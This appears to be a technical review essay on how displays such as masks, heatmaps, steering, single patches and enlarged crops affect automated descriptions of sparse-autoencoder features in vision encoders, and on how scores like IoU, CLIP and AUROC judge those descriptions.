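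The prompts for the two versions are almost identical. Both ask for one sentence giving a fairly general interpretation of the element that all the images share, which may be anything from a low-level visual feature to an abstract concept. The mask prompt explains that the hidden patches make the images look pixelated and tells the captioner to ignore this. The heatmap prompt explains that green marks the element and tells the captioner to ignore the green, so the captioner has to use the colour to find the region but leave the colour out of the description. This is difficult if colours leak into descriptions, as they did for Wang and Zhang.

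Neither prompt let Ferrando and colleagues' captioner decline, so it had to write something for every feature, including those with no clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues, whose black masks were the basis for this display, told their captioner to say that it could not produce a description if the highlighted regions had no clear pattern or were just a few scattered spots.

### Four scores without human labels

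The scores compare each description with the feature's behaviour on new images. For two of the scores, Ferrando and colleagues ran the 50,000 test images of ImageNet through the encoder and took the five that activated each feature most.

For the *IoU score*, a segmentation model such as SAM 2 outlines whatever the description names in each of the five test images. The score is the average IoU between the outlined region and the patches where the feature's activation is above zero.

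Zhang and colleagues scored SAE features this way in 2024. A small language model shortened each description, for example from a sentence about a feature activating on train tracks to "Train tracks". A segmentation system then outlined the tracks.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used a similar procedure for single neurons in LLaVA. They first asked GPT-4o to predict a neuron's response at each patch, but it could not locate the patches well enough, so they switched to a segmentation model. They used Pearson correlation instead of IoU to compare the outlined region with the neuron's actual response strengths.

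This choice can reverse the ranking of two descriptions. Suppose a feature in Gemma 3's 64 by 64 grid responds with strength 1 on the 150 patches of a dog's ear, 0.2 on 450 patches of the rest of the head, and 0 elsewhere. The segmentation model outlines exactly the 150 ear patches for the word "ear", and 650 patches, including all 600 active ones, for "head".

| Description | IoU | Pearson correlation |
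|---|---|---|
| "Ear" | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| "Head" | 0.92 | 0.70 |

IoU favours "head" because it counts faint and strong patches equally. A heatmap would show the captioner that the ear matters most, but the captioner would get a lower IoU if it used that information.

The *CLIP score* is the average similarity between the description and the five test images. Zhang and colleagues used it too, and describe comparing the description with the images. Ferrando and colleagues first apply the feature's mask to each image, so that CLIP compares the description with the active region. (Their printed formula omits the mask, but their text includes it.)

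The other two scores use pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generates from the description and the encoder then processes. The *synthetic activation score* is the feature's mean response to these pictures. *AUROC* is the probability that one of them activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does. For example, if three generated pictures produce activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and three photographs produce 0.3, 0 and 0, the generated picture has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means that the generated pictures do no better than random photographs.

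Both scores penalise a description that is too broad more than one that is too narrow. If a feature responds to all dogs, "dalmatians" will score well because pictures of dalmatians activate it strongly, but "animals" will score badly because many of the pictures will show animals other than dogs.

### What a meaningless description scores

To measure how descriptions unrelated to a feature score, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the blank-image method for 1,000 Gemma 3 features but added a random vector of the same length instead of the feature. The resulting descriptions scored 0.149 on IoU, 0.179 on CLIP, 0.439 on AUROC and 0.008 on synthetic activation. Descriptions from masked top images of the same features scored 0.206, 0.190, 0.740 and 0.365, respectively.

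The synthetic activation score separates real descriptions from meaningless ones very clearly, but the CLIP score barely does. IoU is in between, and meaningless descriptions score surprisingly high on it. This is probably because the feature is active over a wide area in the images with the highest mean activation, so if a phrase makes the segmentation model outline anything large, the outline will overlap with that area.

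Zhang and colleagues' baseline makes their descriptions look much better. The descriptions had an average IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.005 for the random baseline. However, they randomised the images instead of the descriptions, and most features would hardly be active in five random images. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are right.

Xu and colleagues had a similar problem. For neurons that respond mainly to images, descriptions written from top-activating samples had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real responses, compared with 0.140 for descriptions written from randomly chosen samples.

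The type of description also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.39 for descriptions of materials, 0.19 for objects and 0.10 for colours. Colour descriptions had a CLIP score of 20.3, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, compared with a random baseline of 19.6. A display that leads a captioner to name colours would therefore tend to score lower even if the colours were correct.

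### Masks lead on two scores and heatmaps on another

The table gives the results for descriptions written from top images alone.

| Features | Display | IoU score | CLIP score | AUROC | Synthetic activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Masks | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.723 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Masks | 0.194 | 0.188 | 0.782 | 1.453 |
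| Gemma 3, later layer | Heatmaps | 0.186 | 0.187 | 0.857 | 1.609 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Masks | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.768 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.775 | 0.183 |

Masks scored higher on IoU and CLIP for all three sets of features, and heatmaps scored higher on AUROC. The synthetic activation score favoured heatmaps for Gemma 3 and masks, very slightly, for InternVL3. (Synthetic activation scores are comparable only within one set of features, because the strength of responses differs between layers and models.)

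The differences between masks and heatmaps are small, but not negligible relative to the scores of meaningless descriptions. For Gemma 3's middle layer, masks and heatmaps differ on IoU by about a fifth of the gap between masked and meaningless descriptions, and on AUROC and the CLIP score by about a quarter. InternVL3's AUROC difference of 0.007 is much smaller.

Ferrando and colleagues' significance tests compare description methods within one display, not masks with heatmaps. A difference of 0.013 in average IoU over thousands of features may well be more than chance, but they publish neither a test of it nor the spread of the scores.

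### Why the scores probably disagree

Ferrando and colleagues don't discuss this split between the scores. The most likely explanation is that IoU and CLIP scores depend on the active region, while the other two depend on whole generated scenes.

IoU's reference region is the set of patches where the feature is above zero, and a mask leaves exactly these patches visible. A captioner that describes everything it sees under a mask will therefore describe the right region by this measure. The CLIP score has a similar bias, since it compares the description with masked images much like the ones the captioner received. Some of the lead for masks may come from this match between the display and the score rather than from better descriptions of the feature.

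Generated pictures may favour heatmaps for the opposite reason. For example, the captioner described one feature as a bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms, although the feature seems to represent the branches. Given that description, Stable Diffusion will draw a branch along with the bird and blossoms, and the branch will activate the feature. Few random ImageNet photographs contain such prominent branches, so the AUROC will be high. But the segmentation model may well outline the bird, which would make the IoU score low.

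A captioner that is given whole photographs also tends to write descriptions of whole photographs, which are easy for an image generator to draw. If it is given only a brown fragment between black squares, it may write "rough brown surface", and the generator could draw a wall, a rock or a piece of leather. This would lower the AUROC of masks even if the description were roughly correct for the fragment. Lanza and colleagues' complaint that black masks make descriptions less accurate would then apply here too.

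It is also possible that heatmaps give better descriptions of most features and much worse ones of a minority. Comparing AUROC on background features with AUROC on object features would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) scores a feature's description without masking or generating images. A vision-language model receives the description and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and judges whether the description applies to each one. The score compares these judgments with the feature's actual responses. On computer-generated faces with known attributes, the correct labels scored 88.2% and the labels from the paper's automatic method scored 85.2%, so the score ranks good labels close to the correct ones.

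However, this score cannot replace the region scores. The descriptions "dog" and "dog's ear" apply to nearly the same ordinary photographs, so they would score about the same.

Meissen and colleagues also found that the most strongly activating images are not always the best ones for writing descriptions. For satellite images, descriptions written from images above the feature's median activation scored 71.2%, compared with 65.0% for those written from the most extreme images. One feature for pale staining in tissue samples may respond most to empty slides. Ferrando and colleagues' two displays have the same weakness because both use only the top five images.

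### Branches described as birds

The displays differ most clearly in how often the captioner described the wrong part of the picture. Ferrando and colleagues read the descriptions of the 300 features whose IoU scores differed most between the blank-image method and the top-image method. They noticed that the blank-image method often produced a description of a background, such as branches or grass, where the top-image method produced one of an animal. They attribute the top-image method's contextual bias to animals that recur in the top-activating images.

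To count such cases, they had Gemma 3 27B sort every description into "background", "animal" or "other". The table gives the number of features, out of 300, that the blank-image method described as background and the top-image method described as an animal. It also includes their combined method, which gives the captioner the top images while adding the feature to the encoder.

| Encoder | Masks | Heatmaps | Masks, combined method | Heatmaps, combined method |
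|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 23 (7.7%) | 125 (41.7%) | 12 (4.0%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3 | 19 (6.3%) | 125 (41.7%) | 13 (4.3%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The paper reports 47.7% for Gemma 3 with heatmaps, but its count of 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage it reports for the same count in InternVL3.

The captioner made this error five to seven times as often with heatmaps as with masks. This seems to be because a mask removes the bird from the picture if the feature is inactive there, while a heatmap leaves the bird in view and only tints the branches. A green tint may also be hard to notice on leaves and grass, which are common backgrounds for animals, although the study included no other colour.

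Ferrando and colleagues chose the 300 features for their large disagreements, so these percentages are not error rates for all features. Gemma 3's middle layer has 7,690 features that ever activate, and 125 cases would be 1.6% of them if no other feature had this problem. The true rate is probably higher. The paper does not make clear whether the 300 features were the same for both displays.

The count depends on the blank-image description being right. Ferrando and colleagues have some evidence that it is, because those descriptions matched the active regions well. But a feature can fire on grass because an animal is nearby, as in MILAN's example, and a good description would then mention the animal.

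*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same problem on a smaller scale. A vision-language model given a photograph and a heatmap version of it misread the heatmap. Longer explanations did not help, and neither did including the code that produced the heatmap or leaving out the original photograph. When the researchers faded the less active regions instead, the model succeeded consistently across a range of concepts. They concluded that less relevant regions had distracted it. They report examples without counts, but their failure with several prompts suggests that better instructions would not remove the bias.

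Xu and colleagues' examples show how much indicating where a neuron responds can change its description. They dimmed each patch according to the neuron's response, so that only strongly active patches stayed clear. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to indoor settings or rooms when given five unmodified photographs, and to lamps when given the dimmed versions.

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) gives the captioner a masked image, along with the original photograph for reference, and tells it to base its answer only on the highlighted region. If the region is very small, the captioner must consider whether it belongs to a larger object or to a background such as sky or a wall. This might combine the strengths of the two displays, but the original photograph could also lead the captioner to describe the bird again.

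### Adding the feature to a blank image

The blank-image method, which Ferrando and colleagues call *steering*, avoids photographs altogether. They give the vision-language model a white image and let the encoder process it up to the layer where they trained the SAE. At every position p, they then add the feature's direction w_i, which is the SAE decoder's vector for feature i, to the encoder's representation h_p:

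h_p ← h_p + α w_i

The number α, chosen by testing 500 features, sets the strength of the change. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the prompt asks for a description of the element highlighted in the image. Since the image is white, anything specific in the answer should come from the added feature. A black image or random noise gave similar results.

Steering needs no image collection, masks or heatmaps, so its description of a feature cannot mistakenly include a bird from the surroundings. It also takes less computation. To describe one Gemma 3 feature from five photographs, the model must process 20,480 image tokens, after a one-off run over the whole image collection. Steering requires 4,096.

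Zhang and colleagues had tried something similar in 2024. They gave LLaVA a white image, set one feature to a high value and asked what the model saw. Of 100 features for objects, only 11 changed the answer. Ferrando and colleagues may have had better results partly because they changed the image encoder, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed a layer of the language model.

| Features | Method | IoU score | CLIP score | AUROC | Synthetic activation |
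|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Steering | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Combined, masks | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.788 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Combined, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.838 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Steering | 0.204 | 0.182 | 0.773 | 1.473 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Combined, masks | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.810 | 1.691 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Combined, heatmaps | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.908 | 2.156 |
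| InternVL3, middle layer | Steering | 0.220 | 0.191 | 0.655 | 0.141 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Combined, masks | 0.228 | 0.199 | 0.823 | 0.254 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Combined, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.833 | 0.252 |

Steering alone matched or nearly matched masks on IoU in the middle layers and beat them in Gemma 3's later layer. Its AUROC was lower than that of both masks and heatmaps for all three sets of features, by as much as 0.12. Scores for steered descriptions rose as Ferrando and colleagues moved from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 12-billion and 27-billion versions.

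When Ferrando and colleagues gave the three models the blank image without adding any feature, the two smaller ones correctly described a white space, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". If its steered description of a feature mentions a bird, the bird may therefore have nothing to do with the feature.

Steering was better at finding some low-level features. One steered description mentioned a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, and another mentioned converging lines that create perspective. Masks probably make such features hard to describe, because a few visible patches do not show that lines converge across a whole scene.

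### Combining steering with the top images

In the combined method, the captioner receives the top five images, masked or with heatmaps, and the researchers add the feature's direction to the encoder's representation of those images. This strengthens the feature in the representation, so the captioner should be more likely to mention it. For the branch feature, the captioner wrote "Flowering tree branch" and did not mention a bird.

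Ferrando and colleagues say that the combined method is the best on every score, which is essentially true for the middle layers. In Gemma 3's later layer, steering alone had a higher IoU, and with heatmaps the combined method scored slightly lower than plain top images on both IoU and CLIP. The combined method's large gains are in the scores from generated pictures. With masks on Gemma 3's middle layer, it raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.788. Switching from masks to heatmaps without steering raised AUROC to 0.791, so the choice of display mattered about as much as the new method.

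The display affected context bias far more than steering did. For Gemma 3, adding steering to heatmaps reduced the number of backgrounds described as animals from 125 to 116, while replacing heatmaps with masks reduced it to 23, and doing both reduced it to 12. A researcher worried about context bias should therefore change the display before adding steering, although masks may lower AUROC.

### Steering as a check on a description

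Steering can also help decide which top-image descriptions to trust. Ferrando and colleagues used mpnet, the sentence-comparison model, to measure how similar each feature's steered and top-image descriptions were, and kept only the features above a similarity threshold. As they raised the threshold, the average scores of the remaining top-image descriptions rose for both encoders, except for Gemma 3's CLIP score.

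If the invented ear unit had the top-image description "dog on a lawn" and the steered description "soft, pointed flaps of fur", the two would differ enough to flag the unit for a closer look. The check would take only one more short run of the model.

Agreement is limited evidence that the descriptions are correct, though, because both come from the same model and can share its mistakes. Keeping only the features on which the two methods agree also tends to favor features for common objects, which are easy to describe by any method. The rising scores show that the check can sort features, but not that it can correct a bad description.

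Many features have no satisfactory description from any of the three methods. For each feature in Gemma 3's middle layer, Ferrando and colleagues chose the best description by a vote across the four scores, then discarded the feature if that description had an IoU below 0.2 or a synthetic activation score below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 features remained. The combined method won most often, followed by steering and plain top images, which won about equally often.

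Steering also needs a language model that can interpret the encoder's representations. Gu and colleagues point out that Ferrando and colleagues' method relies on this alignment between images and language. Gemma 3 and InternVL3 have it, but an encoder with no language model attached, such as DINOv3, does not. Researchers would first have to train a connection between such an encoder and a language model, or else choose between masks and heatmaps.

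## Features confined to a few pixels or one patch

Ranking images by mean activation favours images where the feature fires over a wide area. The synthetic activation score that Ferrando and colleagues used has the same bias, because it also averages over all positions. They discarded features that scored below 0.3. A feature that fires in only one of Gemma 3's 4,096 patches per image would need an activation of about 1,200 there to reach that threshold. Some of the roughly 2,700 discarded features may therefore have been meaningful but confined to small areas.

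Even with better rankings, a small feature would lose detail at each step between the photograph and the captioner.

### From 25,600 pixels to one cell

Suppose the photograph of the invented dog was originally 2,240 pixels wide, and the dog's collar has a metal tag 160 pixels wide with a readable name engraved on it. Shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels wide leaves the tag 16 pixels wide. The square around the tag shrinks from 25,600 pixels to 256, and the name becomes unreadable.

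The activation map is coarser still. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure an object by how many tokens it spans per side:

S = m s / t

Here m is the object's width in the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks and t is the width of one token in pixels. They use S to predict which objects a vision-language model will miss, but the formula works for any grid of square cells.

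| Map | Tag's width in the input (pixels) | Cells per side of the tag (S) | Width of one cell in the original (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late convolutional layer, 7 × 7 | 16 | 0.5 | 320 |
| Transformer with 16-pixel patches, 14 × 14 | 16 | 1.0 | 160 |
| DINOv3, 16 × 16 | 18 | 1.1 | 140 |
| InternVL3, 16 × 16 | 32 | 1.1 | 140 |
| Gemma 3, 64 × 64 | 64 | 4.6 | 35 |

Gemma 3's map could show roughly where on the tag a feature fired, while the others have about one cell or less for the whole tag. The grid for InternVL3 may be finer than the table suggests. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) count InternVL3's 256 tokens after "pixel shuffle", a step that merges neighbouring tokens before they reach the language model. Ferrando and colleagues trained their SAE on a middle layer of the encoder, before that step.

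Coarse cells limit the score of even a perfect unit. If the 16-pixel tag lies inside a 32-pixel cell and the mask marks the whole cell, the IoU is 256 / 1,024, or 0.25. The IoU falls to 0.125 if the tag straddles two marked cells, and to 0.06 if it straddles four. In general, a detail of width a inside one marked cell of width c has an IoU of (a/c)². With 32-pixel cells, a detail less than 6.4 pixels wide cannot reach Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

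Smaller cells only partly solve this, because details rarely line up with the grid. A 16×16-pixel tag can sit at 256 different offsets relative to a grid of 16×16-pixel patches. It fits exactly in one patch at only one offset and overlaps four patches at 225 of them. If the mask marks all four, the IoU is again 0.25.

After bilinear upsampling, a threshold at half the peak keeps about 630 pixels around one active 32-pixel cell with inactive neighbours. The tag's IoU with this region is 0.41 if it is in the middle of the cell but 0.22 if it is in a corner, although the map could be identical in both cases.

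### The captioner's own grid

The captioner divides the picture into its own tokens, which can be larger than the studied model's patches. Claude's tokens are 28 pixels wide and OpenAI's patches are 32, so a 16-pixel tag in a 224-pixel photograph would span only 0.57 of a Claude token or 0.5 of an OpenAI patch. Shi and colleagues recommend at least 1.5 tokens per side, which is 42 pixels for Claude and 48 for GPT models. Enlarging the photograph about threefold before sending it would make the tag large enough for both.

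Very large images have the opposite problem, because some services shrink them. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) compares how commercial services resize images. Claude shrinks an image until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits in 4,784 tokens. Gemini's default setting uses at most 1,120 tokens for any image. The two OpenAI models in the comparison keep the full size by default, but the service rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches.

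A single top-activating image will rarely reach these limits, but a sheet that combines several may. Five of the original 2,240-pixel photographs side by side are 11,200 pixels wide. Claude would shrink the sheet to 2,576 pixels, which would reduce each tag from 160 pixels to 37. Sending the photographs as separate images avoids this reduction.

### How well multimodal models read small details

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested models on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They grouped the questions by the share of the image that the answer occupied. In the "small" group, the answer took up less than 0.5% of the image, about the area of one cell in a 14 by 14 grid. They then asked the questions again, giving the models both the original photograph and an enlarged square crop around the answer.

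| Model | Small answers, photograph only (%) | Small answers, with crop (%) | Large answers, photograph only (%) | Large answers, with crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 | 55.76 | 36.32 | 45.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 | 69.95 | 50.65 | 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 | 70.35 | 68.60 | 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 | 75.63 | 69.17 | 71.72 |

The crop helped every model, and much more with small answers than with large ones. The researchers also measured attention inside the four open models they tested and found that these models attended strongly to the right region even when they answered wrongly. The models' main difficulty was therefore reading the detail rather than finding it. A contour or heatmap only helps a captioner find a region, so for a very small feature, enlarging the region probably matters more than marking it.

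The models in that table are old, but newer ones also miss small details. Vohra and Xu asked seven models 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. They sent the photograph either unchanged or with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. In a third version, the model selected a region and then received that region cut from the original. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the models.

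| Model | Photograph as is | With tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's first score was low mostly because the service rejected some photographs. It scored 79.0% on the ones the service accepted. Tiles helped the Claude models even on the 304 of 601 photographs that they received at full size, adding 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

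The models also failed in different ways. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not from the whole photograph. The Claude and Gemini models said they could not tell in about half of these cases, but the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of the cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A captioner that behaves like Gemini could give a smudged region a specific but wrong description, even if the prompt allows it to decline. However, these were multiple-choice questions, which always include a plausible answer to guess. When the test was to read a printed code too small to make out, none of the models often claimed to have read it.

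### Enlarging helps more than masking

Enlarging a picture by interpolation adds no information, so it is not obvious why it helps. Ge and colleagues collected questions that a model answered wrongly from a whole photograph but correctly when it also received an enlarged crop from the original. They recovered the exact shrunken image that the model had first received, prepared it in several ways and checked which versions also fixed the error. As a control, they did the same to a random region of equal size. The table gives the percentage of errors fixed for photographs that had lost at least half of their pixels, with the control in brackets.

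| Picture given to the model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken photograph, everything outside the region masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Shrunken photograph and a crop of it, not enlarged | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Shrunken photograph and a crop of it, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

The enlarged crop contained only pixels that the model had already received, but it spread them over more tokens. It fixed two to three times as many errors as the mask. The comparison somewhat favours crops, because Ge and colleagues included only errors that an enlarged crop from the original could fix. Still, a mask does not enlarge a small region, and hiding the surroundings did not make most of these details readable.

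For objects, the benefit grew until the region was 6 to 12 times its original width and then levelled off. For text, it stopped growing at about 4 times, and larger versions did worse. A 16-pixel patch enlarged to 224 pixels is magnified 14 times, slightly past the range where the benefit for objects levelled off.

Captioners are also quickly getting better at seeing small objects. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 needed an object to span 0.76 tokens per side to reach 0.9 on both recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed 0.29 on the same grid. The captioner's difficulty with small objects will probably matter less over time, but the input to an older vision model will stay at 224 pixels.

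### Crops from the original photograph

Shi and colleagues prove that a crop from the full-resolution original can recover information lost when an image is shrunk, but that marking or interpolating the shrunken image cannot. In Ge and colleagues' tests, where the first image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, such a crop was needed to correct 23% to 50% of the errors, depending on the benchmark.

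However, the extra detail can mislead when the goal is to describe a unit. Given the tag at 160 pixels, the captioner might write "name tag engraved with REX". The studied model received 256 pixels in which no name was legible, so the unit cannot have responded to the name. It may respond to any shiny disc, including coins and buttons. Drawing a contour or heatmap on the original photograph causes the same problem, since most current captioners accept far larger images than the studied models do.

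Cropping the studied model's own input avoids this. Ge and colleagues rebuilt the shrunken image with each model's preprocessing code, and a researcher could do the same, then crop the result and enlarge it. The captioner might then write only "shiny disc", which may well be the better description. The crop from the original is still useful for comparison. If the two captions differ, the researcher can take pictures of tags with and without engraving, shrink them to 224 pixels and measure the unit's response to each.

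Even the enlarged crop may show the captioner detail that the unit's layer did not keep. At 14 times magnification, one of Claude's 28-pixel tokens covers 2 by 2 pixels of the studied model's input, whereas the studied model turned the whole patch into one token.

A tight crop can also remove context that the studied model used. *Visual Funnel* (2025) describes this problem for question answering, giving the example of a crop of seated diners that leaves out a person who is standing. Its remedy, supplying crops at several scales, worked significantly better than a single crop.

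### Single patches as the display

The tightest crop is a single patch. A 16-by-16-pixel patch enlarged to 224 by 224 fills the captioner's view but still holds only 256 original pixels. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) shrank photographs to sizes as small as 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged them again and had 66 versions of ten vision-language models classify them. Accuracy began to drop at sizes below 64 by 64 pixels. The models' mistakes were often sensible, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle or a bubble with a balloon.

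Those images usually fit a whole object into 256 pixels, while a patch usually contains only part of one. A patch from the middle of the invented ear would show about 13% of the ear and none of its outline. "Brown fur" would be an accurate caption, but nothing in the patch would justify "ear" or "dog". Isolated patches therefore push descriptions toward colour and texture, even if the unit responds to an object or part of one.

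For units in early layers, however, colour or texture is often the correct description. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers SAE features from every layer of three vision transformers: a supervised classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. Early-layer features often fired in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, which made the whole top-activating images uninformative. The researchers therefore also displayed the top-activating patches and the images' class labels, and used this display to annotate about 6,600 features by hand. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects became more common with depth.

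One feature in the classifier's first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. An 8-pixel corner fits entirely inside a 16-pixel patch at 81 of the 256 possible offsets, or 32%. The display for such a feature has to show exactly the patch where it responds. In a wider crop, the captioner might notice other corners that cross patch boundaries and don't activate the feature, and describe the feature too broadly as "corners".

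The patch display has limits for later features. One feature in the sixth layer fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animal. A forehead patch contains mostly fur, whose colour and length vary from animal to animal, so a captioner given only the patches would probably write "fur". If it also had the whole photographs, it could notice where on each animal the patches lie.

Cropping a patch also removes its position in the image, and some features depend only on position. The researchers found features that fire at a fixed place, such as one row or column, whatever the image shows there. They identified these features by measuring how much information a patch's position gives about whether the feature is active. Cropped patches from such a feature would have no visual content in common, so a captioner would have to invent a connection or give up. Heatmaps over several whole images would show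 the pattern immediately.

The researchers say that adding patches and class labels significantly improved interpretability, but they give no score for the display without them. Their raters, 16 of whom had no background in the field, compared SAE features with neurons and did not compare displays. People wrote all the annotations, and the "object" category includes parts such as a dog's nose. The study is therefore good evidence that patches reveal small early features, but it does not measure how patches affect whether a captioner names a part or an object.

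### Captions for clusters of patches

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) gave patches to a captioner. They studied two kinds of token in a small version of DINOv2. Register tokens are extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and give the model room for internal computation. High-norm or "outlier" tokens are patch tokens with unusually large vectors, and they tend to appear in plain background areas. The team trained separate SAEs on the two kinds at layer 8, defining outliers as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest vectors.

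For each feature, they found the nine patches with the strongest responses and had Gemma 3 caption them as a group. The captions for register features mostly named high-level concepts, while those for outlier features mostly described texture and background. They propose that outlier tokens act as a "texture sink", which holds structural and textural information and keeps it from interfering with the rest of the image.

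The patch display could have produced much of this result. Outlier tokens usually come from plain background, where a small patch contains little except colour and texture. Gemma 3 would probably describe the colour and texture of such a patch whatever the token encoded. Earlier research had suggested that these tokens store information about the whole image, which a picture of the patch would not show.

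Enlargement cannot fix this. A DINOv2 patch is 14 pixels wide, so it holds 196 pixels. Magnifying it 64 times to fill Gemma 3's 896-pixel input would give the model 4,096 tokens for those 196 pixels.

Varma and colleagues checked for bias in Gemma 3 by projecting DINOv2's activations into CLIP's space and comparing them with text concepts. They report strong agreement with the captions but give no figure for it. The check makes it less likely that Gemma 3 simply favours texture words, but it does not remove the effect of location, because the outlier tokens still come from the same background areas.

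Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. But removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47.05%, so the drop hardly depended on which register features were removed. This shows that the model relies on its registers, but it provides little evidence about whether the captions are right.

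A more direct test would be to caption ordinary background patches, whose vectors are of normal size. If Gemma 3 described those in terms of texture just as often, the captions would reflect where the outlier tokens lie rather than what they encode. Varma and colleagues do not report this comparison.

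## Fine-grained bird features: when the right location still does not settle the meaning

Even a display of exactly the patches where a feature fired may not make the feature's meaning clear. A patch of feathers has a colour, a texture and a pattern, and the feature may encode only one of them. Gu and colleagues studied this problem in photographs of birds, cars and everyday objects. In their opening example, two SAE features fire on nearly the same regions of nearly the same photographs, but one encodes whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is.

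### Why every display gives the same picture

Masks, crops, blurred surroundings, contours and overlays depend only on the photograph and the activation map. If two features share both, their masks, crops and overlays are identical. The captioner then receives the same input for each feature and has no basis for describing them differently. A better captioner or a larger crop would not change this.

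For example, one hypothetical feature might respond to any dark bars on a bird's breast, while another responds more strongly the closer together the bars are.

| Photograph | Response of the "bars present" feature | Response of the "bars dense" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Closely barred breast | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sparsely barred breast | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Plain breast | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row separates the two features, and the top-activating images may well not include it. Closely packed bars fill more patches than sparse ones, so a ranking by mean activation puts closely barred birds first for both features. Examining the heatmap more closely wouldn't help either, because one 16-pixel patch can contain several bars.

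An overlay can show how strongly the feature responded, but Gu and colleagues draw theirs on a normalised scale. If each photograph is normalised separately, a sparsely barred breast with a response of 0.1 looks as red as a closely barred one with a response of 1.0.

### A test with pairs of similar photographs

Gu and colleagues measured how well different kinds of evidence explain a feature by giving GPT-5.6-Terra the evidence and two new photographs, then asking which photograph activated the feature more. Guessing would score 50%.

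They trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer of two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 (which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images). The photographs came from two bird datasets, NABirds and CUB, a collection of car models, and ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and encoder, they drew 1,000 features at random from those that passed their filters and chose five pairs of photographs per feature.

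The two photographs in a pair had to be more alike, by the encoder's own measure, than 99% of random pairs, and the feature's response to one had to be less than 15% of its response to the other. This makes the test sensitive to fine distinctions. Suppose that, for the invented density feature, two of the five pairs match a closely barred bird with a plain one, and three match a closely barred bird with a sparsely barred one. With the description "barred breast", the evaluator should get the first two right and guess on the other three, for an expected score of 70%. With "closely packed bars on the breast", it could get all five right.

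### Editing a feature and rebuilding the photograph

Gu and colleagues' own proposal is to change the feature and look at the result. They take the encoder's vector h_p at each patch p, where the feature has activation z_p, and move it along the feature's direction w:

h_p′ = h_p + (γ − 1) z_p w

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting it to 4 quadruples the feature's strength. The edit covers only the patches that hold 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four. The edited vectors then pass through the encoder's last layer, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. If the bars on a bird's breast become denser as γ rises, the feature probably has to do with density.

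The decoder comes from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A representation autoencoder pairs an existing image encoder with a decoder that learns to rebuild images from the encoder's patch vectors. This approach needs a decoder for each encoder, but unlike the blank-image method of Ferrando and colleagues, it doesn't need a language model attached to the encoder, so it works on DINOv3.

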